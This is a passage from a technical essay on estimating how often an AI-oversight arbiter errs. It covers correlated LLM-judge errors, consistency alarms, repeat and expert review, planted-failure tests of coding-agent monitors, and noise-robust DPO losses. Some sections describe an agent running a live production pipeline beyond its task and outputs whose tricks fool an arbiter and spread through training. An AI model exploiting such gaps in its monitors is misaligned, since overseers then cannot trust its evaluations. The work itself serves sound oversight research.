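The assumption of independent errors is the one most likely to fail in AI oversight, because developers often build the other evaluators from the arbiter's own verdicts. Suppose B was trained on the arbiter's labels and learned some of its mistakes. Both are as accurate as before, but they are now wrong together on 5 per cent of cases instead of 1.5 per cent. Their agreement rises from 0.78 to 0.85, so 2 × agreement − 1 rises from 0.56 to 0.70, and the arbiter's estimate becomes:

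a² = 0.70 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.61

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B shares the arbiter's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The estimates overstate the accuracy of the arbiter and B and understate that of C, even though C is the only evaluator whose errors are independent of the others'. The estimated probabilities for individual cases are even less accurate. When the arbiter and B agree against C, they are right 80 per cent of the time, but a developer who used these estimates would put the figure at 98 per cent. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

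Three agreement rates are only enough to estimate three unknown accuracies, so they can't also test the assumption that the evaluators' errors are independent. Adding a fourth evaluator, D, makes a test possible. If all four make independent errors, multiplying the figure for the arbiter and B by the figure for C and D should give the same result as either of the other ways of splitting the four into pairs. Suppose D is independent of the others and 75 per cent accurate. The three products are then 0.21, 0.168 and 0.168, which don't match, so the four evaluators' errors are not all independent.

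The product that differs from the others pairs the arbiter with B and C with D. Shared errors between the arbiter and B would explain the difference, but so would shared errors between C and D. The arbiter's accuracy is 0.85 under the first explanation and 0.89 under the second. Both predict the same frequencies for all the voting patterns, so more cases can't show which is true, and the developer has to know something about how the evaluators were built. Worse, the check can pass if all four share errors to the same degree.

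Statisticians can include dependence between judges in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges' tendency to vote together, which can differ between right and wrong answers. They give an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label with near-certainty, even when each judge's true error rates are known. On three real datasets with six AI judges, their method did better than the classical ones. But the extra terms add unknowns. With three yes/no judges, the full model has 13, and the votes still supply only seven numbers from which to estimate them.

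### How much AI judges share errors

The nine-judge panel mentioned earlier, whose votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people per pair. Kohli then measured the correlation between each two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average was 0.391, which gives:

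effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

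Some of these errors may actually be mistakes or close calls by the human majority. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found only about 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. A separate test of preferences between two responses gave about 2.0. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

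Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this problem. On the main dataset it labelled 70.7 per cent of items correctly, slightly fewer than majority vote did. On another dataset it was 0.8 points more accurate than majority vote.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found stronger dependence among newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of preference comparisons, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten smaller open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, and estimates that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members,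 so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes.

Correlations of this size seriously distort the three-evaluator calculation. In the example above, the errors of the arbiter and B have a correlation of only 0.33. If three yes/no judges were each right 68 per cent of the time and their errors had correlations of 0.39, the calculation would estimate their accuracy at 84 per cent. If each were right 92 per cent of the time, with correlations of 0.56, it would estimate their error rate at about 3 per cent instead of 8.

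A human arbiter paired with two AI judges has the opposite problem. If B and C are AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, and neither shares errors with the human, the agreement between B and C rises from 0.74 to 0.83. The human's estimated accuracy then falls from 0.85 to 0.80, because the AI judges seem to confirm each other. A developer might replace the human because of this estimate.

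These results suggest choosing the other evaluators for both their accuracy and how differently they err. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. But measuring error correlations requires the trusted answers that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

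### What agreement can and cannot establish

If we assume nothing about how evaluators share errors, their votes alone provide no information about how many answers are right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* by considering a panel that responds only to something unrelated to correctness, such as the length of an answer. Such a panel could produce any pattern of votes, whether none, some or all of the answers are right. Assuming that right answers get at least as many favourable votes as wrong ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

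Even rough outside knowledge about the evaluator improves matters. Suppose the arbiter accepts 57 per cent of answers, and the developer knows from elsewhere that it accepts at least 80 per cent of right answers and rejects at least 80 per cent of wrong ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the share of right answers must lie between:

(0.57 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.46 and 0.57 / 0.80 = 0.71

That range is wide, but it holds however strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated. The two 80 per cent figures have to come from something other than agreement, such as methods that gather new evidence on each case.

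A developer who only wants to know which of several models is best may not need to know the judge's accuracy. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when a judge of unknown accuracy can still rank models correctly. With two-level scores, such as right and wrong, it can do so if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. This follows from the earlier equation for average reward, in which a model's acceptance rate is the judge's false-positive rate plus J times the model's true accuracy. If J is positive, and both J and the false-positive rate are the same for every model, the more accurate model has the higher acceptance rate.

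The size of the difference between models remains unknown. If the judge accepts 60 per cent of one model's answers and 50 per cent of another's, the first model is better, but by 10 points if J is 1 and by 50 points if J is 0.2. The judge's accuracy also cannot be inferred from the ranking. Vossler and colleagues show that two judges and four models are enough to recover the ranking when judges may favour their own answers.

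With three or more score levels, even the models' order can be impossible to recover. In the table, the same judge scores two models from 1 to 3. The upper rows give the judge's scores. The lower rows give the true scores if the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2 and makes no other mistakes.

| | Share of 1s | Share of 2s | Share of 3s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, assigned | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
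| Model Y, assigned | 42% | 8% | 50% | 2.08 |
| Model X, true scores if the judge is harsh | 5% | 75% | 20% | 2.15 |
| Model Y, true scores if the judge is harsh | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2.10 |

The same scores could come from a perfect judge, in which case Y is better, or from a judge that is harsh on middling answers, in which case X is better. Either judge would treat the two models alike. With only two levels, a judge equally harsh on both models would lower their scores without changing their order.

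Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumptions about the judge and checks whether the estimated ranking changes. They varied how much the judge's error rates differ between models and how well the judge tells neighbouring scores apart. On three of five benchmarks the rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and new rankings. When they let error rates differ greatly between models, the correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which has competition problems with three-level scores, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, which has two-level scores. The models' scores on Omni-MATH were close together, so small changes in the assumptions could reorder them.

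They also produced 95 per cent ranges for each model's rank that allow for uncertainty about the judge. On MMLU-Pro these ranges contained the true rank of every model, whereas ranges that allowed only for the limited number of questions contained it for 47 per cent of models. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74 and 37 per cent, so even the ranges that allowed for uncertainty about the judge were too narrow.

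It is reasonable to start by assuming that the judge's error rates are equal across models it has never influenced, but this is much less likely to hold after a model has been trained on the judge's verdicts. In Zhou's experiment, training against a judge raised the judge's false-positive rate from 65 to 91 per cent. Comparing acceptance rates before and after training would therefore have shown a large apparent improvement, even though accuracy hardly changed.

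### Alarms that use only logic

Some conclusions about a group of evaluators need no assumption about independence. When three evaluators give yes/no verdicts and disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. In the original example they disagree on 38.5 per cent of cases, so their average error rate is at least 12.8 per cent. The true average is 15 per cent. Logic alone doesn't show how much of the error is the arbiter's. The upper limit on the average error rate is about 87 per cent, which is too high to be useful, because all three could be wrong whenever they agree.

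*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into an alarm. The developer sets a minimum accuracy that every grader must reach on every type of verdict. A program then checks the graders' verdicts against every possible answer key, and the alarm goes off if there is no key under which all the graders meet that minimum.

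His example uses the 25 MT-Bench comparisons described earlier, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors. Each verdict is A, B or a tie. The simplest version of the alarm looks only at how often each grader gave each verdict:

| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The other grader | 4 | 18 | 3 |

The 25 correct answers can be divided among the three verdicts (A, B and tie) in 351 ways. If the correct answer were A every time, the first grader could be right on at most five of the 25. If the correct answers were eight As, nine Bs and eight ties, the second grader could be right on at most three of the eight ties.

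Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46 per cent, but this threshold is too low. If the answer key had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, the first grader could be right on 5 As, 10 Bs and all 4 ties, and the second on 4 As, all 15 Bs and 3 ties. Both would then be at least 67 per cent accurate on every type of verdict. No other key allows a higher minimum, so on these counts the alarm goes off only when the required accuracy is above 67 per cent.

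The alarm can't go off falsely as long as a correct answer key exists. The true key is one of the possibilities the program checks, so if every possibility rules out the required accuracy, the true one does too. This guarantee doesn't depend on the subject, the number of cases or whether the graders copied each other. But if the questions have no right answers, as with matters of taste, the alarm might only show that two people like different things.

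The drawback of this certainty is that the alarm misses many failures. Measured against the majority of human experts, one grader was right on only 25 per cent of the As and the other on only 14 per cent of the ties, yet the alarm would not go off with the required accuracy set at 50 per cent.

The alarm also can't identify which grader is at fault. The true answer key might match the first grader's verdicts exactly, in which case the second is at fault, or it might match the second's. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that a developer can include a proposed answer key as one more grader. A final arbiter's verdicts could be included in the same way. If the alarm then went off, the fault might lie with the arbiter or with the graders it was supposed to check.

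Counting verdicts also misses some conflicts. Two graders who each accept 10 of 20 answers have identical totals, even if they never accept the same one. Comparing their verdicts case by case would reveal the conflict, since only one of them can be right about each answer. Corrada-Emmanuel gives equations for this stricter comparison. But it still can't detect an error that every grader makes, because an answer key that matches their shared verdicts is always possible.

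Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for other signs of error when a panel agrees. They combine the judges' uncertainty with a measure of how far each judge departs from a prediction based on the rest of the panel. Where possible, they also test whether the verdict changes with the order of the two answers or the grading instructions. On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote of 17 AI judges disagreed with the human label on 34 per cent of comparisons, but on only 20 per cent of the half that this method rated safest. The method can help a developer choose which cases to recheck, but it would still rate a mistake as safe if every judge made it confidently, whatever the order or instructions.

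### Paying evaluators for informative agreement

The methods so far take the verdicts as given. Peer prediction, an approach from economics, instead tries to make evaluators report honestly when nobody can check their answers, by paying them according to how their reports compare with other people's. Paying for agreement alone would encourage everyone to approve everything. One common design therefore subtracts the agreement that two evaluators would reach on unrelated cases:

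payment = agreement on the same case − agreement on different cases

Two evaluators who approve everything always agree, whether they judge the same cases or different ones, so they earn nothing. The arbiter and B in the original example agree on 78 per cent of the same cases and 50 per cent of different ones, so the payment is 0.28. With independent errors and an even mix of answers, the payment is half the product of their *a* values, so an arbiter would earn nothing by guessing without reading and would earn more by taking more care.

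This gives a reviewer who is tired or tempted to rush a reason to do the work. It can't correct an honest mistake, and it doesn't prevent reviewers from coordinating on something easier than the truth. If the arbiter and B both approved the longer half of the answers, they would agree on every shared case and on half of the unrelated ones, so they would earn 0.50, nearly twice what they earned for judging the answers properly.

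## Estimating the error from repeat reviews, deeper reviews and planted cases

Existing votes give only limited information about the final arbiter. To learn more, a developer has to collect new evidence on some of the cases, and the easiest way is to show the arbiter the same case twice.

### Repeat review

Suppose the arbiter makes random errors at a rate *e*, and the developer slips old cases back into the queue once the arbiter has forgotten them. The two verdicts differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

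reversal rate = 2 × e × (1 − e)

If the arbiter reverses 18 per cent of its verdicts, its error rate is 10 per cent, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18.

This assumes that every case is equally easy to get wrong. Suppose instead that the arbiter is always right on four-fifths of cases and guesses on the rest. Its error rate is still 10 per cent, but it now reverses only 10 per cent of its verdicts, so the formula gives about 5 per cent. Repeat reviews also miss stable mistakes, because the medical expert who remembers an outdated dose will approve it both times. The result is therefore best read as a lower limit.

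People quite often change their answers when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. If every change were a random slip between two options, the error rate for each judgment would be 20 per cent. However, the participants could also answer "about the same", and some may have changed their minds.

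Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had about 400 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's own usual answer, and answers changed more often on choices that involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to choose more or less at random, while others came to rely on fewer factors. A reversal may be a slip or a correction made after careful thought, and the reversal rate doesn't distinguish between them.

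AI judges can be very consistent but still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. But Qwen picked the answer in its favoured position 69 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so 62.5 per cent of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

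Swapping the order of the answers for the second review exposes this bias. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with human annotators, whose ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But a swap can't expose a preference for confident-sounding answers, because that preference would be the same in either order.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with itself about 86 per cent of the time, but that different judges agreed with one another only 76 per cent of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, and the judges were equally prone to them, the two figures would be about the same. The gap suggests that the judges also have stable differences, which repeating one judge's reviews would not reveal.

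### Deeper review

Another option is to send a random sample of the arbiter's verdicts to a slower and better reviewer, such as a panel of experts. Statisticians call this double sampling. It can catch mistakes the arbiter makes consistently, as long as the panel doesn't share them.

Suppose the panel reviews 100 verdicts and overturns 12. The 95 per cent interval for the overturn rate runs from about 7 to 20 per cent, and the panel would have to review about 1,000 verdicts to narrow it to 2 percentage points either side.

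The panel makes mistakes too. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the arbiter's, it overturns 95 per cent of the arbiter's wrong verdicts and 5 per cent of the right ones:

0.12 = 0.95 × e + 0.05 × (1 − e)

e = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.078

The arbiter's error rate is therefore about 8 per cent, with an interval of roughly 2 to 16 per cent. Four or five of the 12 reversals are probably the panel's own mistakes.

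This calculation moves the assumption up one tier, because the developer now has to know the panel's accuracy. The result depends heavily on the accuracy figure used.

| Assumed accuracy of the panel | Estimated error rate of the arbiter |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0% |
| 98% | 10.4% |
| 95% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 2.5% |

The estimate also depends on whether the panel's errors are independent of the arbiter's. Suppose the panel is wrong on exactly five of the 100 cases. The arbiter made 7 mistakes if it was right on all five, but 17 if it was wrong on all five, because the panel then confirmed five of its mistakes. Panel members should therefore judge each case before they see the arbiter's verdict, since people who see an answer first tend to favour it.

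Deeper review still improves the estimate if the panel makes fewer mistakes than the arbiter and makes them on different cases. In this example, treating the arbiter as infallible underestimates its error rate by 8 points, while treating the panel as infallible overestimates the arbiter's error rate by 4. The panel can also take far more care because it sees only a sample. Its members might spend a day on a case or run an experiment, which would be impractical for every verdict.

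The panel's accuracy is also an estimate, so the result should include its uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how. The researchers used an AI classifier to label pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On pairs with known labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recalculated their results 10,000 times, each time drawing different error rates consistent with those counts. They assumed that the rates held for pairs of human reviews, although the labelled set contained none.

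A deeper reviewer may also apply a different standard. *ContextRL* (2026) used a reward model with extra context to check reasoning as well as final answers. In one pass through the training data, the model found mistakes in the reasoning of about 20,600 responses whose final answers matched the key, or 8.9 per cent of all responses. A developer who wanted only correct final answers would not count these as errors. The developer therefore has to make sure that the arbiter and the panel apply the same standard before comparing their verdicts.

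### Planted cases

A developer can test the arbiter without a better reviewer by planting known faults in some of the work and checking whether the arbiter approves it. This measures false positives, and including work known to be good measures false negatives. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a very simple version, in which some of the pairs that annotators compared were identical.

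*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a more realistic version to test 16 AI models as monitors. The researchers took real coding sessions and had an AI editor insert one failure into each, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. A filter removed implausible results, such as those where the editor had invented a tool's output without a matching request, leaving 2,904 sessions. Each monitor scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. It was given the type of failure to grade, but not what the editor had inserted or where.

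The monitors differed widely. In one session, an agent told only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The session's reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Averaging repeated answers from the same model barely improved most models' scores, because it cancels noise but leaves bias. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better.

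Planting a failure establishes that it is there, but not how serious it is. To score severity, Apollo Research used a longer chain of AI models that knew what the editor had inserted, and revised the chain until it matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular, because AI models supplied the labels for testing AI models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference scores. The two models may share a bias, or the reference scores may be wrong where the two agree. Testing only whether the monitor detects the planted failure would be simpler and would avoid much of this problem.

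Airports have tested security officers with planted cases for years. X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. It took roughly 100 planted images per officer for the scores to reliably separate stronger officers from weaker ones. That number grew to 189 as average scores rose, because most officers were then near the top of the scale. The officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images.

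The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who did better on the planted images were more likely to find these items. But the officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Planted cases can therefore rank reviewers correctly and still overstate how many natural errors the reviewers catch.

One reason is that planted cases can look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged 34 per cent to have visible flaws or to show an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65 per cent when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it projected the threat into a closed bag.

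Planting errors can also change how people work. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when only 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do. If planted errors make up a tenth of an arbiter's queue, the arbiter may become more alert, and the measured error rate would then apply only while the planting continues. The added alertness may be a good reason to continue it.

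In AI oversight, the hardest errors to imitate are the ones training has selected because reviewers miss them. If planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, the developer will overestimate how many natural errors reviewers catch.

Expert-written errors may come closer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with notes by experts on what is wrong. The notes also let a developer check whether a reviewer found the actual mistake. In some of the programming examples, an argument correctly calls a program wrong but blames the wrong part of it. An arbiter who rejects a program for such a reason is right only by luck, and might accept the next program with the same fault.

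### Later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a verdict was right, without another review. Suppose an arbiter approves 900 programs and rejects 100. Within six months, 27 of the approved programs fail because of faults the arbiter should have caught. At least 3 per cent of the approvals were therefore wrong, and the figure may rise as more faults appear.

Nobody uses the rejected programs, so the developer could check them by running a random 50 in an isolated test environment. If 10 work as intended, about 20 per cent of the rejections were wrong. This check is harder when trying a rejected output would be dangerous, as with a drug dose. Outcomes also arrive late, and after six months the developer may already have trained several models on the verdicts.

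### Tasks that experts can check

Sandwiching experiments test oversight on tasks where experts already know how to judge the result. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who can't do the task well alone, and experts, who can. The non-experts supervise the model, and researchers use the experts' answers to measure how well the non-experts did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer difficult exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long passages. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without help.

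Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right, possibly because harder questions led to longer conversations. But people could also have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the chatbot on the rest, which requires no skill at spotting its mistakes. This strategy helps less as models learn what the people know. In the later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, on unfamiliar subjects, people helped by a chatbot did worse than the model alone.

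*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who cannot fully specify the software they want or reliably check the result. It compares what a model produces under their supervision with what it could produce under an expert's.

These experiments estimate how often a non-expert arbiter errs on tasks that experts can grade. Developers most want to know the error rate on tasks that nobody can grade, and have to assume that the results apply there too. The experts' answers can also be wrong, so the estimates need the same correction as a panel's verdicts.

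### Which cases to review again

People asked to oversee an AI system don't naturally choose a random sample. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most first tried to regrade everything. They later proposed concentrating on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers and students whom the AI had failed. These are sensible places to look for errors, but the error rate there is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

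A random sample has the opposite weakness, because it can miss rare errors. If a trick that fools the arbiter appears in one output in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. Training can then make the trick common. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker's false-positive rate was very low at the start. Debate has a similar problem, since an error rate measured on ordinary questions may not hold for the questions that debaters choose.

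A developer can combine the two approaches by dividing the verdicts into groups and drawing a random sample from each. One group should contain accepted outputs with features that have become more common during training, such as a new phrase, format or style of argument. Suppose the developer has 10,000 verdicts and can carry out 300 deeper reviews. For simplicity, assume the panel is always right.

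| Group | Verdicts | Reviewed | Overturned | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with a feature that is spreading | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Accepted, others | 7,500 | 100 | 4 | 300 |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 200 |

The panel overturned 18 per cent of the verdicts it saw, but that figure gives too much weight to the small first group. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 700 errors, or 7 per cent. A purely random sample of 300 would give about the same overall rate, but only about 15 cases would come from the first group, about 6 of them errors, so the developer could easily miss the pattern.

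That pattern matters more than the average. If training increases the number of accepted outputs with the feature from 500 to 5,000 out of the same total of 8,000, the overall error rate rises from 7 to 23 per cent, even though the arbiter's accuracy on each group hasn't changed. The method can't help with a feature nobody has noticed, so some of the budget should always go to random cases from the rest.

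The developer also has to repeat the estimate when the model changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that the same AI judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A model also changes during training, so the developer needs to review a new sample of its outputs at each stage.

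## Soft labels and corrected losses

A developer who has estimated the final arbiter's error rate can use the estimate in training. They can replace plain "correct" labels with soft labels, which are probabilities, or keep the plain labels and change the loss, the formula that training is meant to minimise. Both methods require the developer to decide what the probability refers to.

### What a 7 to 3 vote can mean

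Suppose ten reviewers compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. A soft label of 0.7 for A describes the spread of opinion, since another reviewer from the same group would have about a 70 per cent chance of preferring A.

The chance that the verdict is wrong differs from the share of reviewers who voted against it. Suppose either A or B is right, each reviewer picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If A and B were equally likely to be right before the vote, a 7–3 vote for A puts the odds in its favour at (0.8 / 0.2)⁷⁻³, or 256 to 1.

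The vote also doesn't record how strongly each reviewer prefers A or B. Suppose the reviewers rate the pair from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better). If the seven who prefer A each give +1 and the three who prefer B each give −3, the average is −0.2, which slightly favours B.

| What the soft label describes | Value for the 7 to 3 vote |
|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | 0.70 for A |
| Chance that A is right, with reviewers who are 80% accurate | 0.996 |
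| Chance that A is right, with reviewers who are 60% accurate | 0.84 |
| Strength of preference, in the example above | −0.2, slightly in favour of B |

The choice of label has a large effect on a reward model, which turns a preference probability *p* into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.70 gives a gap of 0.85, and a label of 0.996 gives 5.5. The 0.996 label is justified only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If all seven reviewers learned the same outdated rule, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

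When there is only one final arbiter, the developer can't derive a soft label by counting votes and has to use an estimated error rate or the arbiter's stated confidence, which may itself be inaccurate.

### When several verdicts are defensible

Sometimes a split vote involves no error. Suppose ten reviewers decide whether a reply is too informal under a company's style guide, and seven say yes. If the form had asked for every verdict they considered reasonable, all ten might have ticked both "yes" and "no", or seven might have ticked only "yes" and three only "no". When reviewers must pick one answer, both cases produce the same seven-to-three vote.

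Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one reading, so a reviewer can regard several verdicts as correct. They warn that people and AI judges may settle such cases differently when they have to choose one verdict, which distorts the scores developers use to compare judges. They recommend collecting every verdict each reviewer would accept.

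In the example, either all ten reviewers would accept a judge's answer of "no", or only the three who voted "no" would. Scoring the judge against the majority counts its answer as an error in both cases, and a soft label of 0.7 doesn't distinguish them. Treating the three "no" votes as mistakes would be worse, because it would train a model to be certain about a question the style guide leaves open.

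### Two losses for flipped preferences

The best-known corrections for preference labels apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model used in ordinary RLHF and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. For each comparison, it measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one:

m = β × [ln(new / starting probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new / starting probability of the rejected answer)]

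The loss is L(m) = −ln σ(m), where *m* is the margin and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the recorded preference. If β is 1, and the preferred answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, then *m* is ln 9, or 2.20, and this probability is 90 per cent.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two ways to allow for an arbiter that flips a share *e* of preferences at random. L(−m) is the loss with the recorded preference reversed.

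smoothed loss = (1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m)

robust loss = [(1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

The smoothed loss, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, replaces a plain label with a soft label of 1 − e. The robust loss subtracts the term for the reversed label, which the smoothed loss adds. Its average over random label flips equals the loss that the correct labels would have given.

Take the earlier example in which careful judges prefer A 90 per cent of the time and the arbiter flips a fifth of the labels. With unlimited data, the three losses lead to these results:

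| Loss | Implied preference for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust | 90% | 2.20 |

Smoothing widens the gap. The flips have already pulled the preference from 90 to 74 per cent, and the soft label pulls it further towards 50. Smoothing does limit overconfidence, though. A large model can memorise a pair that the arbiter labelled only once, and the ordinary loss would then keep increasing the margin. With *e* at 0.2, the smoothed loss stops increasing it at 1.39.

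The robust loss removes the bias but makes training noisier. At a flip rate e of 20 per cent, it multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the reversed one. At 45 per cent the multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5, so each wrong label distorts training far more before the errors average out. For a simplified class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error grows at most in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e). Keeping that bound constant takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, the same factor as for detecting a preference from flipped labels.

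At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels contain no information. The smoothed loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. The robust loss is undefined because it divides by zero.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that the robust loss withstood added noise better than ordinary or smoothed DPO in tests on film reviews and assistant replies. Their theory assumes that the developer knows *e*. In practice, they suggest trying several values and checking the results on held-out data. But if the held-out labels come from the same arbiter, this mainly tests how well the model predicts that arbiter.

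### A loss that discounts unlikely labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a third loss, with versions for reward models and for DPO:

loss = −ln[(exp(m) + a) / (exp(m) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that a noisy arbiter would record the label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start with the same expression but reject it because its average differs from the loss on correct labels. But both have their minimum at the same point, and in the example above this expression also recovers the 90 per cent preference.

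The losses differ in how strongly each label pushes the policy. The table shows the push towards the recorded preference when *e* is 0.2. The policy strongly disagrees with the label at a margin of −4 and strongly agrees with it at +4.

| Loss | Policy strongly disagrees | Policy undecided | Policy strongly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
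| Robust | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The robust loss keeps pushing the policy toward a label even when the policy already agrees with it. This is a drawback when the arbiter judges each pair only once, because the policy can keep growing more confident in a wrong label. The new loss gives little weight to labels to which the policy assigns very low probability. This protects the policy from accidental labeling errors, but it also limits the effect of an expert's correct label when the policy is confidently wrong.

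Wang and colleagues tested DPO training on assistant replies and summaries, with 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before preference training. The table shows averages over the six conditions.

| Loss | Win rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate, Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Smoothed | 70.7% | 63.6% |
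| Robust | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.9% | 79.4% |

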